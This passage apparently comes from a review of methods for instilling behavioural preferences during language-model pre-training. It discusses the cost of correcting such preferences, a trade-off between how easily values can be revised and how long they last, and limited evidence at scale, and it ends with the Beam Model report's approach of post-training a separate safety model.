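A more serious problem is that the developer must choose the preferences before seeing how the model behaves. Correcting a bad scoring rule could mean repeating pre-training, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 H100 hours each. Tice and colleagues answer that documents added late allow quicker changes. But the charter experiments suggest that late additions are also easy to override, so a developer may have to choose between making values easy to revise and making them last.

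How these methods work in the largest models is also uncertain. Apart from the charter study, the experiments that put preferences into pre-training used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Korbak and colleagues found that bad outputs kept declining as training continued. Minder and colleagues found a larger benefit at the larger of their two model sizes, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

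The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious approach. The developers removed sexual content and personal information from the pre-training data but left the principles of behaviour until after pre-training. They trained a separate safety model from the same pre-trained checkpoint, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to combine its behaviour with that of a more capable teacher. If the principles change, they can retrain the safety model and repeat the distillation without repeating pre-training.
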